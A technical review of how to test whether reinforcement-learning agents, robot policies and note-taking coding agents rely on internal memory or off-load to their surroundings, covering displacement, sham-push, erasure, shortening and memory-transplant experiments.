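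So the hold must do more than let time pass. While the robot stands in the wrong basin, its sensors keep feeding the wrong position into its internal neurons. A simple model shows the difference this could make. Suppose an internal value $m$ is +1 when it favours the correct basin and −1 when it favours the wrong one, and that it moves gradually toward the current input $x$:

$$m_t=\lambda m_{t-1}+(1-\lambda)x_t$$

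If the input is blank ($x=0$), then after $n$ updates $m=\lambda^n$, which shrinks but never changes sign. If the input keeps indicating the wrong basin ($x=-1$), then $m=2\lambda^n-1$, which becomes negative once $\lambda^n$ drops below one half. The robot's network updates 20 times per second, so with $\lambda=0.95$, one second of blank input leaves $m$ at 0.36. One second in the wrong basin takes $m$ to −0.28, and the robot's memory would then indicate the wrong destination.

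On this reading, the robot's internal state follows its position with a delay. Normally, the robot's position keeps refreshing its memory, and that memory helps it return to the right position after a small disturbance. The curve would then measure how quickly new observations overwrite the old state. Holding the robot with its sensors switched off would help separate overwriting from fading, but blank readings may be unlike anything in training and could themselves disrupt the memory. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025), unfamiliar observations contaminated the memory of agents playing simple video games and altered their choices long afterwards.

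### Delay curves in later experiments

Fan and Obst (2026) produced a cleaner delay curve in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy for Robot Air Hockey* by training their agents to expect interruptions. A simulated arm defends a goal, and the puck disappears from the agent's observations for up to half a second. The arm's mallet stays fixed for the first 100 milliseconds, while the puck is visible, so its position can't hold information about the shot when the blackout begins. Many shots come in pairs that reach almost the same point by different paths and then head for opposite sides of the goal. At the start of the blackout, the agent's current observation is identical for both shots in a pair.

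With no blackout, an agent with recurrent memory saved 99.6% of shots and a memoryless agent saved 90.7%. With a 400-millisecond blackout, they saved 96.9% and 33.3%. Both agents could do the task when they saw the puck throughout, so the blackout accounts for most of the gap at 400 milliseconds. Erasing the recurrent agent's memory when the blackout began cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%.

Another type of network in the same study received the last ten puck observations, which cover about 200 milliseconds. With a 400-millisecond blackout, it still saved 86.0% of shots, although its window no longer showed the puck. Fan and Obst did not establish how. The arm could move during the blackout, so its position may have carried the information, as the robots' position did in the maze. If so, fixing the mallet beforehand prevented off-loading only until the arm could move.

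A curve can also come mostly from the disruption that the test causes. *DRAM* (2026) adds a recurrent memory to a robot-manipulation policy and tests the effect of resetting that memory at regular intervals. Success was 99.0% with resets only between episodes, 91.3% with a reset every 256 frames, and roughly 73% to 76% with resets every 128, 32 or 8 frames. The original policy, with no added memory, succeeded 96.0% of the time, so these tasks barely require the added memory, and the drop does not show that the robot needs to remember events from more than 128 frames ago. Most of the loss probably came from putting a policy that had learned to rely on its memory into states it had rarely or never experienced. *DRAM* therefore presents the curve as a measure of sensitivity to interruption, not of how far back the memory reaches.

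### Training robots with less scope for off-loading

Carvalho and Nolfi also tested whether robots would develop better memory if off-loading were harder. They first evolved robots 17 centimetres across in corridors 29 centimetres wide, which left little room for different positions. Most of the best robots learned to reach only one of the four destinations, and so succeeded in about a quarter of trials. In two of the ten runs with the CR controller, the best robot reached three destinations. The robots could evidently navigate the narrow corridors, but most had not learned to use the lights to choose their route.

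In the next experiment, Carvalho and Nolfi kept the wide corridors but disturbed the robots throughout evolution. Every 50 milliseconds, there was a 15% chance that the simulator would shift a robot sideways by 3 to 9 centimetres and turn it by up to 15 degrees, which amounts to about three disturbances per second. These robots did much worse than those that had evolved without disturbances, even when tested in an undisturbed maze.

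CR robots disturbed in only half of their trials, called CRp2, did much better than those disturbed in every trial (*p* = 0.004). The best CRp2 robot did about as well in normal conditions as the best CR robot, and it recovered from most displacements even after a three-second hold.

The original CR robot failed after three seconds, but the CRp2 robot had the same type of network and took the same test, so a robot of this type can find its way back after a long hold. The CRp2 robot had also practised correcting its course throughout evolution, and some of its advantage could come from better steering, which would raise its recovery rate at every delay. If its memory also lasted longer, its recovery rate would decline less between no hold and three seconds. The small shifts in its training did not include being held in place, so its recovery after a long hold was more than a repetition of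 what it had practised.

### Whether off-loading blocks memory

Carvalho and Nolfi's experiments respond to a concern that an easy solution without memory can stop a better one from evolving. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2014), in *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors*, adapted a T-maze to require communication, memory or learning. When they selected robots for success, evolution often settled on simple behaviours that used none of these. Novelty search, which selects for new kinds of behaviour, often produced the intended abilities. Ollion, Pinville and Doncieux (2012), in *With a little help from selection pressures*, proposed countering this problem with an additional objective that rewards controllers for having a memory.

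Both sides agree that off-loading can prevent memory from developing in some tasks. In the simple T-maze, following a wall works so well that there is no selection pressure to evolve memory, as Carvalho and Nolfi acknowledge. They chose the double maze because off-loading alone only partly solves it. The CR robot developed some usable memory there while continuing to off-load, so off-loading does not always rule out memory.

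They also explain why off-loading appeared in every successful robot. A robot that starts to move left slightly before a left turn tends to do better, so selection favours starting earlier and earlier. Eventually the robot starts moving while the light is still in view, so it no longer has to remember the light through a delay. A robot that relied on memory alone would have to combine "turn left here" with "avoid the wall on the left", without knowing exactly where in the junction it was. Off-loading avoids this conflict because the same reactions to walls work throughout the maze.

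Their stronger claim, that off-loading promotes memory, has less support. The narrow-corridor result shows that removing off-loading was not enough to produce memory with this evolutionary method, but not that off-loading must come before memory. Bakker's LSTM agents learned to remember a cue in a corridor one cell wide, where off-loading was impossible, though they used a different learning method and didn't have to avoid walls.

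Another possible explanation for the CRp2 robots' success is that moderate disturbance helps evolution in general, whether or not the robots learn to off-load first. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, evolved simulated carts to balance two poles on surfaces with different slopes and friction. Carts did best when the set of test conditions changed every 100 generations, rather than every generation or never, even though the task did not require them to remember a cue.

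Carvalho and Nolfi tested the order more directly in one experiment. They let CR robots evolve undisturbed for 2,000 generations, long enough to learn off-loading, and then disturbed them for another 2,000. If off-loading were a useful step toward memory, these robots should have beaten those disturbed from the start. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.36), although ten runs per group are too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit.

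Carvalho and Nolfi note that in the best CRp2 run, the robot learned to handle undisturbed trials before displaced ones. This is weak evidence that one skill led to the other, because a displaced robot has to do everything an undisturbed robot does and also recover from the displacement. They leave open whether a robot could solve the maze using internal memory alone.

### Results from the best robot of ten

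The displacement results for each type of controller come from a single robot, the best of ten. Carvalho and Nolfi chose it for its undisturbed success, not for how well it recovered. Even 2,400 trials are weak evidence about the other nine, so the results show that evolution can produce a CR robot with a hybrid strategy, but not how often it does so. Across all ten runs, the three types of controller did not differ significantly in undisturbed success, and only a minority of runs came close to perfect performance.

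Later descriptions of the experiment do not fill this gap. Carvalho's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Behaviour in Evolving Robots* (2017), presents the double T-maze study as evidence for a hybrid solution, and Pezzulo and Nolfi describe the recurrent robot's strategy as mixed. Both draw on the original work, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. The experiments by Martin and colleagues on paths and landmarks are independent, but they used only agents that respond to the current observation, so they can't show whether off-loading helps or hinders the development of internal memory.

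In a newer T-maze experiment, *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) trained eight networks at each corridor length to copy an expert that turned according to an early cue. In one version, all eight kept the cue to the end of corridors of 5 and 10 cells, but only seven did at 20 cells, three at 40 and five at 80. Reporting only the best network would have hidden the failures at the three longer lengths. Carvalho and Nolfi could have tested all ten CR robots with 240 trials each without changing the total of 2,400. The standard error for a robot that recovered 60% of the time would have been about three percentage points, small enough to show which of the ten had a usable memory.

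## Ruling out other reasons for recovering or failing after a displacement

Déletang and colleagues use two rules to interpret their test. An agent that returns to its original wall and collects the reward must be using internal memory, and an agent that continues along the new wall is off-loading. Both rules worked in their corridor, where the agent without memory failed as expected, but neither holds in general. An agent can remember the cue and still fail because the push confused it or left it too little time. An agent can also recover without remembering anything, for instance if it can still see the reward.

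### Unfamiliar states

A displaced agent may fail simply because it has rarely been in such a situation. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a severe case in agents trained to play Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding enemies. When the experimenters started a trained agent at a random position on the grid, it mostly stood still, and it often lost without completing a single line segment. An agent trained on random starting positions earned 90% as much as the original agent earned from its usual start, so the new positions were not much harder in themselves.

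The Amidar agents had no early cue to remember, so they can't have failed by forgetting one. In a T-maze, the same behaviour could easily be mistaken for a lack of memory.

Witty and colleagues distinguish "off-policy" states, which the agent could reach but normally doesn't, from "unreachable" states, which no policy could reach from the usual start. Their agent's episodes were shorter when they started from unreachable states, and its predictions of future reward were less accurate. A position beside the right-hand wall after a grass cue is off-policy, since the agent could walk there, but a careless push can produce an unreachable state, such as a robot arm in a pose that its joints don't allow.

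If one agent recovers from a push more often than another, it may have had more varied training rather than a better memory. Agents that began each training game with 50 random moves did better in every test, and from unreachable states they earned nearly twice as much reward as the original agent. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly found that agents in a small navigation task did better from new starting states, including unreachable ones, when they learned from more varied stored experience. *Explore-Go* (2024) and *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) suggest that extra states help an agent learn which differences between situations don't matter.

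Robot policies have the same weakness. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboRecover*, tested six policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. All six succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starting states. The best policy succeeded 64.4% of the time from states where something had already gone wrong, such as a dropped object. Starting that policy 30 steps earlier, when less had gone wrong, raised its success rate to 74.0%. The written instruction stayed available throughout, so the policies didn't have to remember what to do. The exact rates depend partly on how the benchmark chose its states, because it kept only those where a group of reference policies succeeded 10% to 90% of the time.

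The best way to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause of a failure is to move the agent into a familiar state. In the corridor task, the experimenter can record where undisturbed agents are after a sand cue and move an agent that saw grass to one of those positions at the same step. A reactive agent then receives exactly the observation it would receive in an ordinary sand episode, so unfamiliarity can't explain its failure. Unfamiliarity is harder to rule out for an agent with internal memory, because grass in memory and a right-hand wall in view are each familiar, but the agent has rarely had both at once.

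Pushing the agent by different distances helps tell these explanations apart. A wall-follower should switch ends abruptly once the push brings the other wall into view, whereas an agent in unfamiliar territory should get gradually worse with distance, even when the push leaves it on the correct side. Déletang and colleagues found a gradual decline in a separate test that involved no early cue. An agent trained only with rewards in the southern quarter of a room collected 98.6% of rewards there, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north. An agent trained on the whole room collected at least 98.5% everywhere, so the northern rewards weren't harder to collect.

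It also helps to check that the task can still be completed from the new state. In a second set of simulated tasks, Li and colleagues collected states from failed episodes and let the policy that had failed try again. It succeeded only 15% to 20% of the time, while the best other policy succeeded 58% to 70% of the time from the same states. The comparison is biased against the original policies, because the states came from their own failures, but it shows that most of the states were recoverable.

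### Sham pushes

Besides changing the agent's position, a push may make the simulator pause, skip a frame or show an old image, and any of these could cause a failure. A sham push reproduces the interruption but leaves the agent where it was.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of disturbances to robot policies, includes comparisons that work much like sham pushes. In one test, the simulator abruptly changed the robot's joint positions mid-movement. In another, it left the robot alone but froze the camera images at about the same point in the task, for roughly an eighth of the task's normal length. The experimenters also tried moving the robot back to its earlier pose after the displacement. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

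| Policy | Undisturbed | Displaced | Images frozen, not displaced | Displaced, then moved back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 62.9 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3 | 78.3 | 71.3 | 96.3 |
| Anchor-Align | 91.3 | 68.8 | 58.1 | 90.0 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 81.2 | 58.8 | 92.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 93.3 | 71.3 | 98.8 |

Freezing the images hurt all five policies more than displacing the robot did. If a simulator froze the camera while moving the robot, an experimenter could therefore blame the new pose for failures caused by the old images. Moving the robot back restored four of the policies to within about five points of their normal success rate, so most of their drop in success came from the new pose. OpenVLA-OFT did even worse after being moved back, which suggests that the interruptions themselves disrupted it.

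An invented example shows how a sham push can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an LSTM agent in the wide corridor reaches the correct end in 98 of 100 undisturbed runs, half with each cue. When the experimenter pushes it to the opposite wall, it succeeds in only 52 of 100. From these results, the agent seems to rely on the wall about half the time.

The experimenter then runs the same program but puts the agent back on its original tile, and the agent succeeds in only 54 of 100 runs. A wall-follower would have done much better, because it would still have been beside the correct wall. The experimenter inspects the program and finds that it sends the agent one blank observation during every push. The experimenter removes the blank observation and repeats both tests.

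| Invented test | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No push | 98 |
| Push, with a blank observation | 52 |
| Sham push, with a blank observation | 54 |
| Push, no blank observation | 95 |
| Sham push, no blank observation | 97 |

The agent remembered the cue all along, and the blank observation was disrupting its memory. The effect of changing its position is the difference between the push and the sham push, not between the push and an undisturbed run:

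$$\text{effect of position}=\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{push})-\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{sham})$$

With the blank observation, this difference is 0.52 − 0.54 = −0.02, whereas comparing the push with undisturbed runs gives −0.46. The 95% interval around −0.02 extends about 14 percentage points either way, so a moderate effect of position is still possible. The corrected program also gives −0.02, but its interval extends only about five points either way because both success rates are close to 1.

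Putting the agent back on its own tile tests the effect of the interruption but not of the sudden change of view. To test the change of view, the experimenter can move the agent to another place on the same side. Moving it forward or back along the wall is best, because a wall-follower moved even one tile toward the middle may lose sight of the wall and fail.

### Disturbed, overwritten and overruled memories

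An agent may remember the cue until the push, then lose it because of what it sees next. Wang and colleagues tested how easily this happens in agents trained on simple video games. They recorded episodes, altered one earlier observation or shuffled the first few, and recalculated which actions the agent would prefer later. Adding noise to a single frame could change the preferred action many steps afterwards. Shuffling also changed the agents' preferences, even though the frames themselves were unaltered.

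Wang and colleagues trace this sensitivity to a flaw in what the agents learned. In some versions of the games, the current screen contains everything the agent needs, so the past should have no effect on its estimate of future reward. Yet observations from the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial effect in every game and with all seven types of memory tested. An agent that gives weight to irrelevant history can make mistakes when that history looks unusual. But the experiment measured preferences along recorded episodes, so it doesn't show how often the agents would have lost.

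A sudden push creates this kind of history. The agent sees the left-hand wall and then, one step later, the right-hand wall, without crossing the corridor. Choosing a familiar destination doesn't help, because the jump itself is unfamiliar. The experimenter can instead walk the agent across with forced steps, so that it sees the floor in between. Another control is to push the agent across for one step and then return it to its original wall. A wall-follower should still succeed, so a failure suggests that the brief visit disturbed the agent's memory.

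Ordinary observations can also overwrite a memory. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) studied a robot policy that keeps a long-lasting "anchor" observation alongside its 30 most recent ones. After its memory was cleared, the policy took a new anchor from what it observed next. A pushed agent could similarly replace "left" with "right" after a few steps beside the right-hand wall.

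Carvalho and Nolfi found that recovery declined with delay, which could reflect either overwriting or fading of the agent's memory. Varying where the agent waits would help to separate the two. If its memory is fading, it should do worse after waiting, wherever it waits. If the wrong wall is overwriting its memory, it should do worse after waiting beside that wall than after waiting in the middle of the corridor, out of sight of both walls.

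An agent may also remember the right information but rely more on what it currently sees. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding by Liao and Cao that robot policies used their stored history mainly when the current image was degraded. In the corridor, such an agent would follow whichever wall it saw and use its memory only when it saw none. If pushed to the opposite wall, it would look like an agent that only follows walls. Pushing it to the centre after each cue would distinguish the two, because only an agent that uses its memory there would turn left after grass and right after sand.

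### Whether the agent can sense the push

In Déletang and colleagues' model of agent and world, the memory $m_t$ depends only on the previous memory and the current observation. A push changes the world state without sending the agent a separate signal, so the agent can detect it only through later observations. If the push moves the agent between two tiles with identical views, the agent cannot detect the move.

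This is a particular problem for agents that work out their position from their own movements. The memory systems that Wang and colleagues tested receive the agent's last action along with each observation, which gives them the information they need to do this. If $v(a_{t-1})$ is the movement that the last action normally produces, the agent can update its estimated position $\hat x$ as follows:

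$$\hat x_t=\hat x_{t-1}+v(a_{t-1})$$

A push of distance $D$ is not included in this sum, so the estimate stays wrong by $D$ until the agent sees something that corrects it. Suppose an agent remembers that an invisible platform is six tiles to its right, and the experimenter moves the agent two tiles to the right without it noticing. The agent will walk six tiles and stop two tiles beyond the platform. Its memory of the platform's location was accurate, but scoring the run only as a success or failure would count it as a memory failure.

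If the agent overshoots by two tiles after a push of two and by four after a push of four, it is using an outdated position estimate. A landmark that lets it correct the estimate should remove the error. If the agent has forgotten the platform's location, its errors should not depend on the size of the push, and a landmark should not help unless it also reveals the platform.

Robots can sense some disturbances much better than others. A robot arm that measures its own joint angles can immediately detect that something has moved it, but it cannot tell from those angles whether an object has shifted on the table. *HELM* (2026) tests robots by moving an object up to five centimetres in each direction or switching the state of the gripper, with no visual indicator. A robot that fails such a test may not have detected the change. Comparing paired rollouts with and without the disturbance helps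 to check this. If the robot's action probabilities are the same in both, it has not yet responded to the disturbance.

Sensing a push can also help an agent recover without remembering the cue. An agent that detects a move of three tiles to the right could walk three tiles back and then follow its original wall. This requires internal memory, but only of how far it has moved. Pushing the agent the same distance along the wall would help identify this strategy, because an agent that undoes every displacement would walk back to where it had been, while one that remembers the cue could carry on to the junction.

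### Running out of time

Crossing back takes time, so an agent that normally finishes just before the time limit may fail after a push even if it remembers the cue and knows where it is. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* counts episodes that run out of time as failures, whereas Li and colleagues give each policy a full new allowance of steps from the disturbed state.

The experimenter should extend the time limit by at least the length of the detour and record whether the agent reaches the correct end, the wrong end or neither. A wall-follower would go to the wrong end, while an agent that is too slow or badly confused would often reach neither. If the agent reaches the correct end in those unfinished runs when given extra time, it had not forgotten the cue.

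### Recovering without remembering the cue

The simplest explanation for a recovery, other than memory, is that the agent can still see what it needs. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 93.3% of episodes after its robot was displaced, but the instruction still specified which object to move and where to put it, so this success is evidence of robust control rather than memory.

In a maze where grass signals a left turn, the experimenter can remove the grass or replace it with sand once the agent has passed it. An agent that remembers the grass should still turn left. If it turns right, it can still see the cue or something that changed with it. An agent that can see the reward from the junction can walk toward it without remembering the cue, so the experimenter can hide the reward until the agent has chosen a side.

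The experimenter can rule out a cue stored in the agent's heading by turning every agent to face straight along the corridor after the push. If an agent recovers without this turn but not with it, and a sham turn that ends in the original heading doesn't prevent recovery, the agent was probably relying on its heading. The gridworld agents that Déletang and colleagues tested could step in any of four directions without turning, so heading was not a concern.

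An agent that receives the last four frames, as the Amidar agents did, may also recover because the old wall is still in its input. Wang and colleagues note that a fixed window of frames is enough for tasks that depend on a fixed number of recent steps, such as a version of Breakout in which the ball disappears.

The control is to hold the agent in its new position until every frame from before the push has left the window. With a four-frame window, this takes at least four observations. A sharp drop in recovery at that point would suggest that the agent was using the window. The agent must not be able to move during the delay, or it could use the old frames to change its position before they leave the window.

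An agent that defaults to one side recovers after only one of the two cues, so the experimenter should report results for each cue separately.

No single control rules out every alternative, but the combinations of results below narrow the possibilities considerably. "Push" means a push to the wall opposite the one that matches the cue, except where noted in the table.

| Pattern of results | What it supports |
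|---|---|
| Goes to the pushed side after both cues; succeeds after a sham push and a push along the same wall | The agent relies on its position, though it may hold an unused memory of the cue |
| Fails equally often after a push and a sham push | The interruption causes the failures, so the test says little about memory |
| Gets gradually worse with distance, even on the correct side | The states are unfamiliar |
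| Follows the wall when it sees one; turns according to the cue from the centre | The agent remembers the cue but trusts the wall more |
| Succeeds if released at once; fails after waiting beside the wrong wall but not after waiting in the centre | New observations overwrite the memory |
| Misses a remembered place by the distance of the push | The agent remembers the place but has not updated its own position |
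| Reaches neither end, but reaches the correct one with more time | The time limit causes the failures |
| Recovers after one cue and fails after the other | The agent has a default side |
| Recovers until the old frames leave its input, then fails abruptly | The agent relies on recent frames |
| Recovers after both cues, with the cue and reward hidden, headings equal and old frames gone | The agent uses internal memory of the cue, or of something that depended on it |

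## Erasing, shortening, transplanting and editing the memory itself

A displacement changes the world and leaves the agent's memory alone. The complementary test leaves the agent where it is and changes its memory. In the notation for the loop between agent and world, the experimenter measures

$$\Pr(a_t\mid do(m_{t-1}=m'),\,o_t)$$

where $m'$ is the memory that the experimenter puts in place of the agent's own. Any change in the action probabilities establishes dependence on memory. What else follows depends on how $m'$ differs from the original.

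| Operation | What the experimenter does | Informative result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | Replaces the memory with zeros or noise | Success falls to what an agent could achieve without the information | Which information mattered |
| Freeze | Holds the memory at an early value | Success survives, so the early value was enough | Why the agent failed, if it did |
| Shorten | Rebuilds the memory from the last $k$ observations | Success keeps rising as $k$ grows | What the agent kept from the older observations |
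| Transplant | Starts a second agent with the first one's memory | The second agent does better than with an empty memory | Whether the first agent used the information |
| Edit | Changes one piece of content | The agent competently does what the new content implies | That the content is unused, if nothing changes |

Erasing can miss a memory that the agent uses only as a backup. Suppose an agent in the wide corridor follows a wall when it sees one and relies on its memory of the cue when it doesn't. It still turns correctly if the experimenter erases its memory while it is beside the correct wall, or pushes it to the centre with its memory intact. It fails only when the experimenter both erases its memory and pushes it to the centre, so it is worth running the two manipulations separately and together.

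There is also no neutral way to erase a memory. Overwriting it with zeros, like any reset in mid-episode, can disrupt the network as well as remove information. Overwriting it with random noise can do the same, because the network has probably never encountered such a state.

### Noise and frozen memory in a robot policy

The experiments in *μVLA* show how large this side effect can be. The policies, which learned by imitating demonstrations and not from reward, control a simulated robot arm from camera images, a written instruction and the arm's own position. Their memory is 64 "tokens", each a list of 4,096 numbers, which the network rewrites at every step.

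In one task, RememberColor5, the robot briefly sees a coloured cube. The table is then empty for a few steps before five cubes appear, and the robot has to touch the one with the same colour. In TakeItBack it has to return an object to its original position, and in InterceptMedium it has to deflect a rolling ball toward a target.

The experimenters ran 100 episodes for each combination of policy, task and condition. In one condition the memory worked normally, in another random noise replaced it before every decision, and in a third it stayed at the value it had after the first step. These are the best policy's success rates, in per cent, beside those of a separate policy trained without memory tokens.

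| Task | Trained without memory | Normal memory | Noise | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RememberColor5 | 9 | 94 | 9 | 36 |
| TakeItBack | 87 | 99 | 21 | Partly retained |
| InterceptMedium | 39 | 47 | Lower than normal | 7 |

Noise lowered success for all three policies on every task where they had done reasonably well. *μVLA* concludes that the policies read their memory when they act, and the evidence for this dependence is strong.

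The size of the drop is a poor measure of how much the robot needs to remember. A policy trained without memory succeeds at TakeItBack 87% of the time, so remembering the past seems to add about 12 percentage points. Noise lowered success by 78 points, and zeroing the memory in a related test reduced it to zero. Most of that loss must come from disrupting a network trained with sensible values in those 64 places. On RememberColor5, however, noise left the robot exactly as successful as the policy trained without memory, so losing the colour could explain the whole drop.

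Freezing the memory is more informative about its content. On RememberColor5, the agent succeeded 36% of the time with frozen memory (95% interval roughly 27% to 46%), compared with 9% with noise. The memory formed at the first step must therefore already contain information about the colour that the policy can use.

It is less clear why the robot did not do better. A memoryless policy that received the first image again at every step succeeded 96% of the time, so that image does contain the colour. Perhaps the network needs several images of the cube to store its colour reliably. Its memory may also have to record that the wait is over. In a recorded episode, the memory changed abruptly when the coloured cube disappeared and again when the five cubes appeared, which a frozen memory cannot do.

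On InterceptMedium, performance was much worse with a frozen memory than with no memory. Catching a ball requires up-to-date information about its motion, and a memory frozen at the first step supplies only old information. A large drop after freezing can therefore mean that the stale memory misled the policy, rather than that the policy lacked information it needed.

Another test lengthened the wait without altering the memory. During training, the cube was visible for one to five steps, and the table was then empty for one to five. When both phases lasted three steps, the best policy succeeded 93% of the time, but its success rate fell by about three quarters when the wait reached 20 steps. Another policy, trained with errors propagated back through eight steps instead of two, succeeded only 31% to 38% of the time, but did so at every wait up to 100 steps. Erasing the memory at a single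 wait length would have shown that both policies depend on it, but not how their success rates change as the wait grows.

### Blank and borrowed notes in coding agents

On long tasks, an agent built on a language model can accumulate more text than fits in its context. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to keep notes in files. When the context fills up or a stage of the task ends, the environment prompts the agent to write a continuation file of at most 8,192 bytes. It then clears the conversation and gives the agent the task instructions and the location of the file, which the agent has to open itself.

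The tasks were repairing software, answering research questions, building machine-learning models and making sets of six linked purchases. In one shopping task, the colour of the phone case the customer chose first determines which curtain to buy fourth. By then the environment has cleared the earlier conversation several times.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the notes mattered, using episodes in which the agent had saved notes before its first reset. Immediately after that reset, they split each episode into three branches. The first kept the notes, the second emptied the note files, and the third replaced their contents with notes of matching length from a different task of the same kind. The task state, all other files and the random sampling state were the same in each branch.

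Emptying the notes cut success by an average of 14.1 percentage points across the four kinds of task, and substituting another task's notes cut it by an average of 11.5. Both changes lowered success on every kind of task. Emptying the notes reduced success most in shopping, by 29.4 points, compared with an average of 9 points for the other three. Substitution reduced it most on research questions, by 16.7 points.

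The borrowed notes serve as a sham intervention. An agent that opens an empty file might fail because it has never seen one, but the borrowed notes looked like ordinary notes and still reduced performance, so the content must matter. They did slightly less harm than the empty file, perhaps because the agent detected that they described a different task, but the difference of 2.6 points is too small to rely on without a confidence interval.

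The agents also relied on files more than these figures suggest, because repairs to a program and half-finished scripts stayed in place, and the agent could learn from them what it had been doing. In one undisturbed episode, an agent training a classifier saved a continuation file that was only an unfilled template. After the reset, it found the file useless and recovered its place from its own draft program. It noticed that the draft used the same half of the data for training and validation, and fixed the error.

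Removing part of a trained agent's memory is also different from training an agent without it. In another test, Luo and colleagues let the trained agent use only the continuation file. Its success rate in shopping fell from 97.1% to zero because it kept trying to write notes elsewhere. An agent trained from the start with only the continuation file learned to put everything there and averaged 41.8% over all four kinds of task, compared with 54.4% for the unrestricted agent. The first agent's drop to zero therefore reflects how it had organised its notes and isn't evidence that shopping requires more than one file.

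### Whether notes in files are internal memory

Luo and colleagues call the files the agent's long-term memory state, and also say they preserve information "outside the active context". Both descriptions are reasonable, but only the second fits the distinction between internal memory and off-loading. In the four rules for agent and world, the files belong to the world state $w_t$, because the agent changes them by acting and they affect it only when it opens them and receives their text as an observation. Under these rules, note-taking is a deliberate form of off-loading, and the context is the nearest thing such an agent has to $m_t$.

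One could instead treat the model and its private folder as a single agent. Nothing else normally wrote to that folder in these experiments, so the combined system behaves much like an agent with a large, slow internal memory. This choice affects what one can conclude from the 14.1-point drop. If the files count as outside the agent, the test resembles rotating a maze to move a mouse's scent marks, and the drop shows that the agent relies on traces it left in its surroundings. To test that agent's internal memory, an experimenter would have to alter the conversation still in its context.

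The distinction matters in practice because another program, or a colleague tidying a shared folder, can change a note without changing the model. The agent will then act on the altered note, just as a wall-follower acts on the wrong wall.

### Shortening the memory of a blind navigator

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, measured how far back an agent's memory reaches by limiting how many past observations the memory could include. Erasing a memory all at once does not show this.

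Their agents had to reach a given point in a simulated copy of a real house. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. It had no camera or touch sensor, and observed only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it had started. An LSTM combined these observations into a memory. The agent learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it.

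In houses they had never encountered, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. An earlier agent with a depth camera had managed 94.0%. The blind agents' paths were less direct, which Wijmans and colleagues measured with a score called SPL:

$$\mathrm{SPL}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i\,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeds in episode $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the length of the route the agent took. The blind agents scored 62.9%, and the agent with the camera scored 83.0%. A simple "bug" algorithm, which heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits, scored 46% even when the experimenters told it which way to turn at each wall.

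The blind agents also spent most of their time near walls. In the wide corridor, wall-following let agents avoid having to remember. Here, blind agents use it to locate the walls, so wall-following can occur with or without internal memory.

To shorten the memory to $k$ steps, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt it before every action. They set the LSTM's state to zero, fed in only the last $k$ observations in order, and let the agent act on the result:

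$$m_{t-k}=0,\qquad m_i=M(m_{i-1},o_i)\quad\text{for } i=t-k+1,\dots,t$$

With $k=1$, the agent had only its current observation, and its success rate was close to zero. It still knew its own position and the goal's, so it lacked only a record of what had happened on the way, such as which walls it had bumped into. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, half the maximum episode length. An agent travels 89 metres on average in that many steps.

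The curve has the same weakness as erasing. In training, the memory started from zeros only when the agent was at its starting point. A shortened memory starts from zeros when the agent is already partway through a house, and some of the loss could come from that mismatch. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed limit from the beginning. Even with 256 steps, the longest limit they could train, these agents did worse than agents with unlimited memory. Unfamiliarity with the limit can't explain this, so observations more than 256 steps old must be useful. For memory lengths between 256 and 1,000 steps, the only evidence comes from agents that had not trained with a limit.

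Shortening the memory doesn't show what the agent keeps from those steps. It could be a map of the rooms, a list of dead ends or just a running tally of failed directions.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues adapted Emil Menzel's experiment with chimpanzees. Menzel's helper carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. When released, the animal took shortcuts between the hiding places instead of retracing the helper's path.

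In the artificial version, one blind agent first travels from a start $S$ to a target $T$. A second agent of the same design, called the probe, then starts at $S$ with the first agent's final memory instead of the usual zeros, and has to reach $T$. Wijmans and colleagues trained the probe to use such memories. This training couldn't affect the first agent, so it couldn't teach that agent to store information for the probe. They then tested the pair in houses where neither had trained, so any information the probe had about the layout at the start had to come from the first agent's single journey.

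The probe's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The probe rarely followed walls and skipped most of the first agent's detours.

Comparing the two agents overstates the effect of the transplant. Wijmans and colleagues also trained probes that began with an empty memory, and so had no more information than the first agent had at the start. They gave other probes the memory of an LSTM with random weights that they had moved along the first agent's path. This second control matters because even a random recurrent network retains some trace of its inputs, which a probe might learn to read. The two controls performed equally well, and probes given the trained agent's memory beat both by 13 points of SPL and four points of success.

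The controls must therefore have scored about 72%. About 13 of the 22 points by which the probe beat the first agent came from the contents of the memory, and only those are evidence of what the first agent had stored. The other nine appeared even when the memory was empty, so some other difference between the two agents, perhaps in their training, must explain them.

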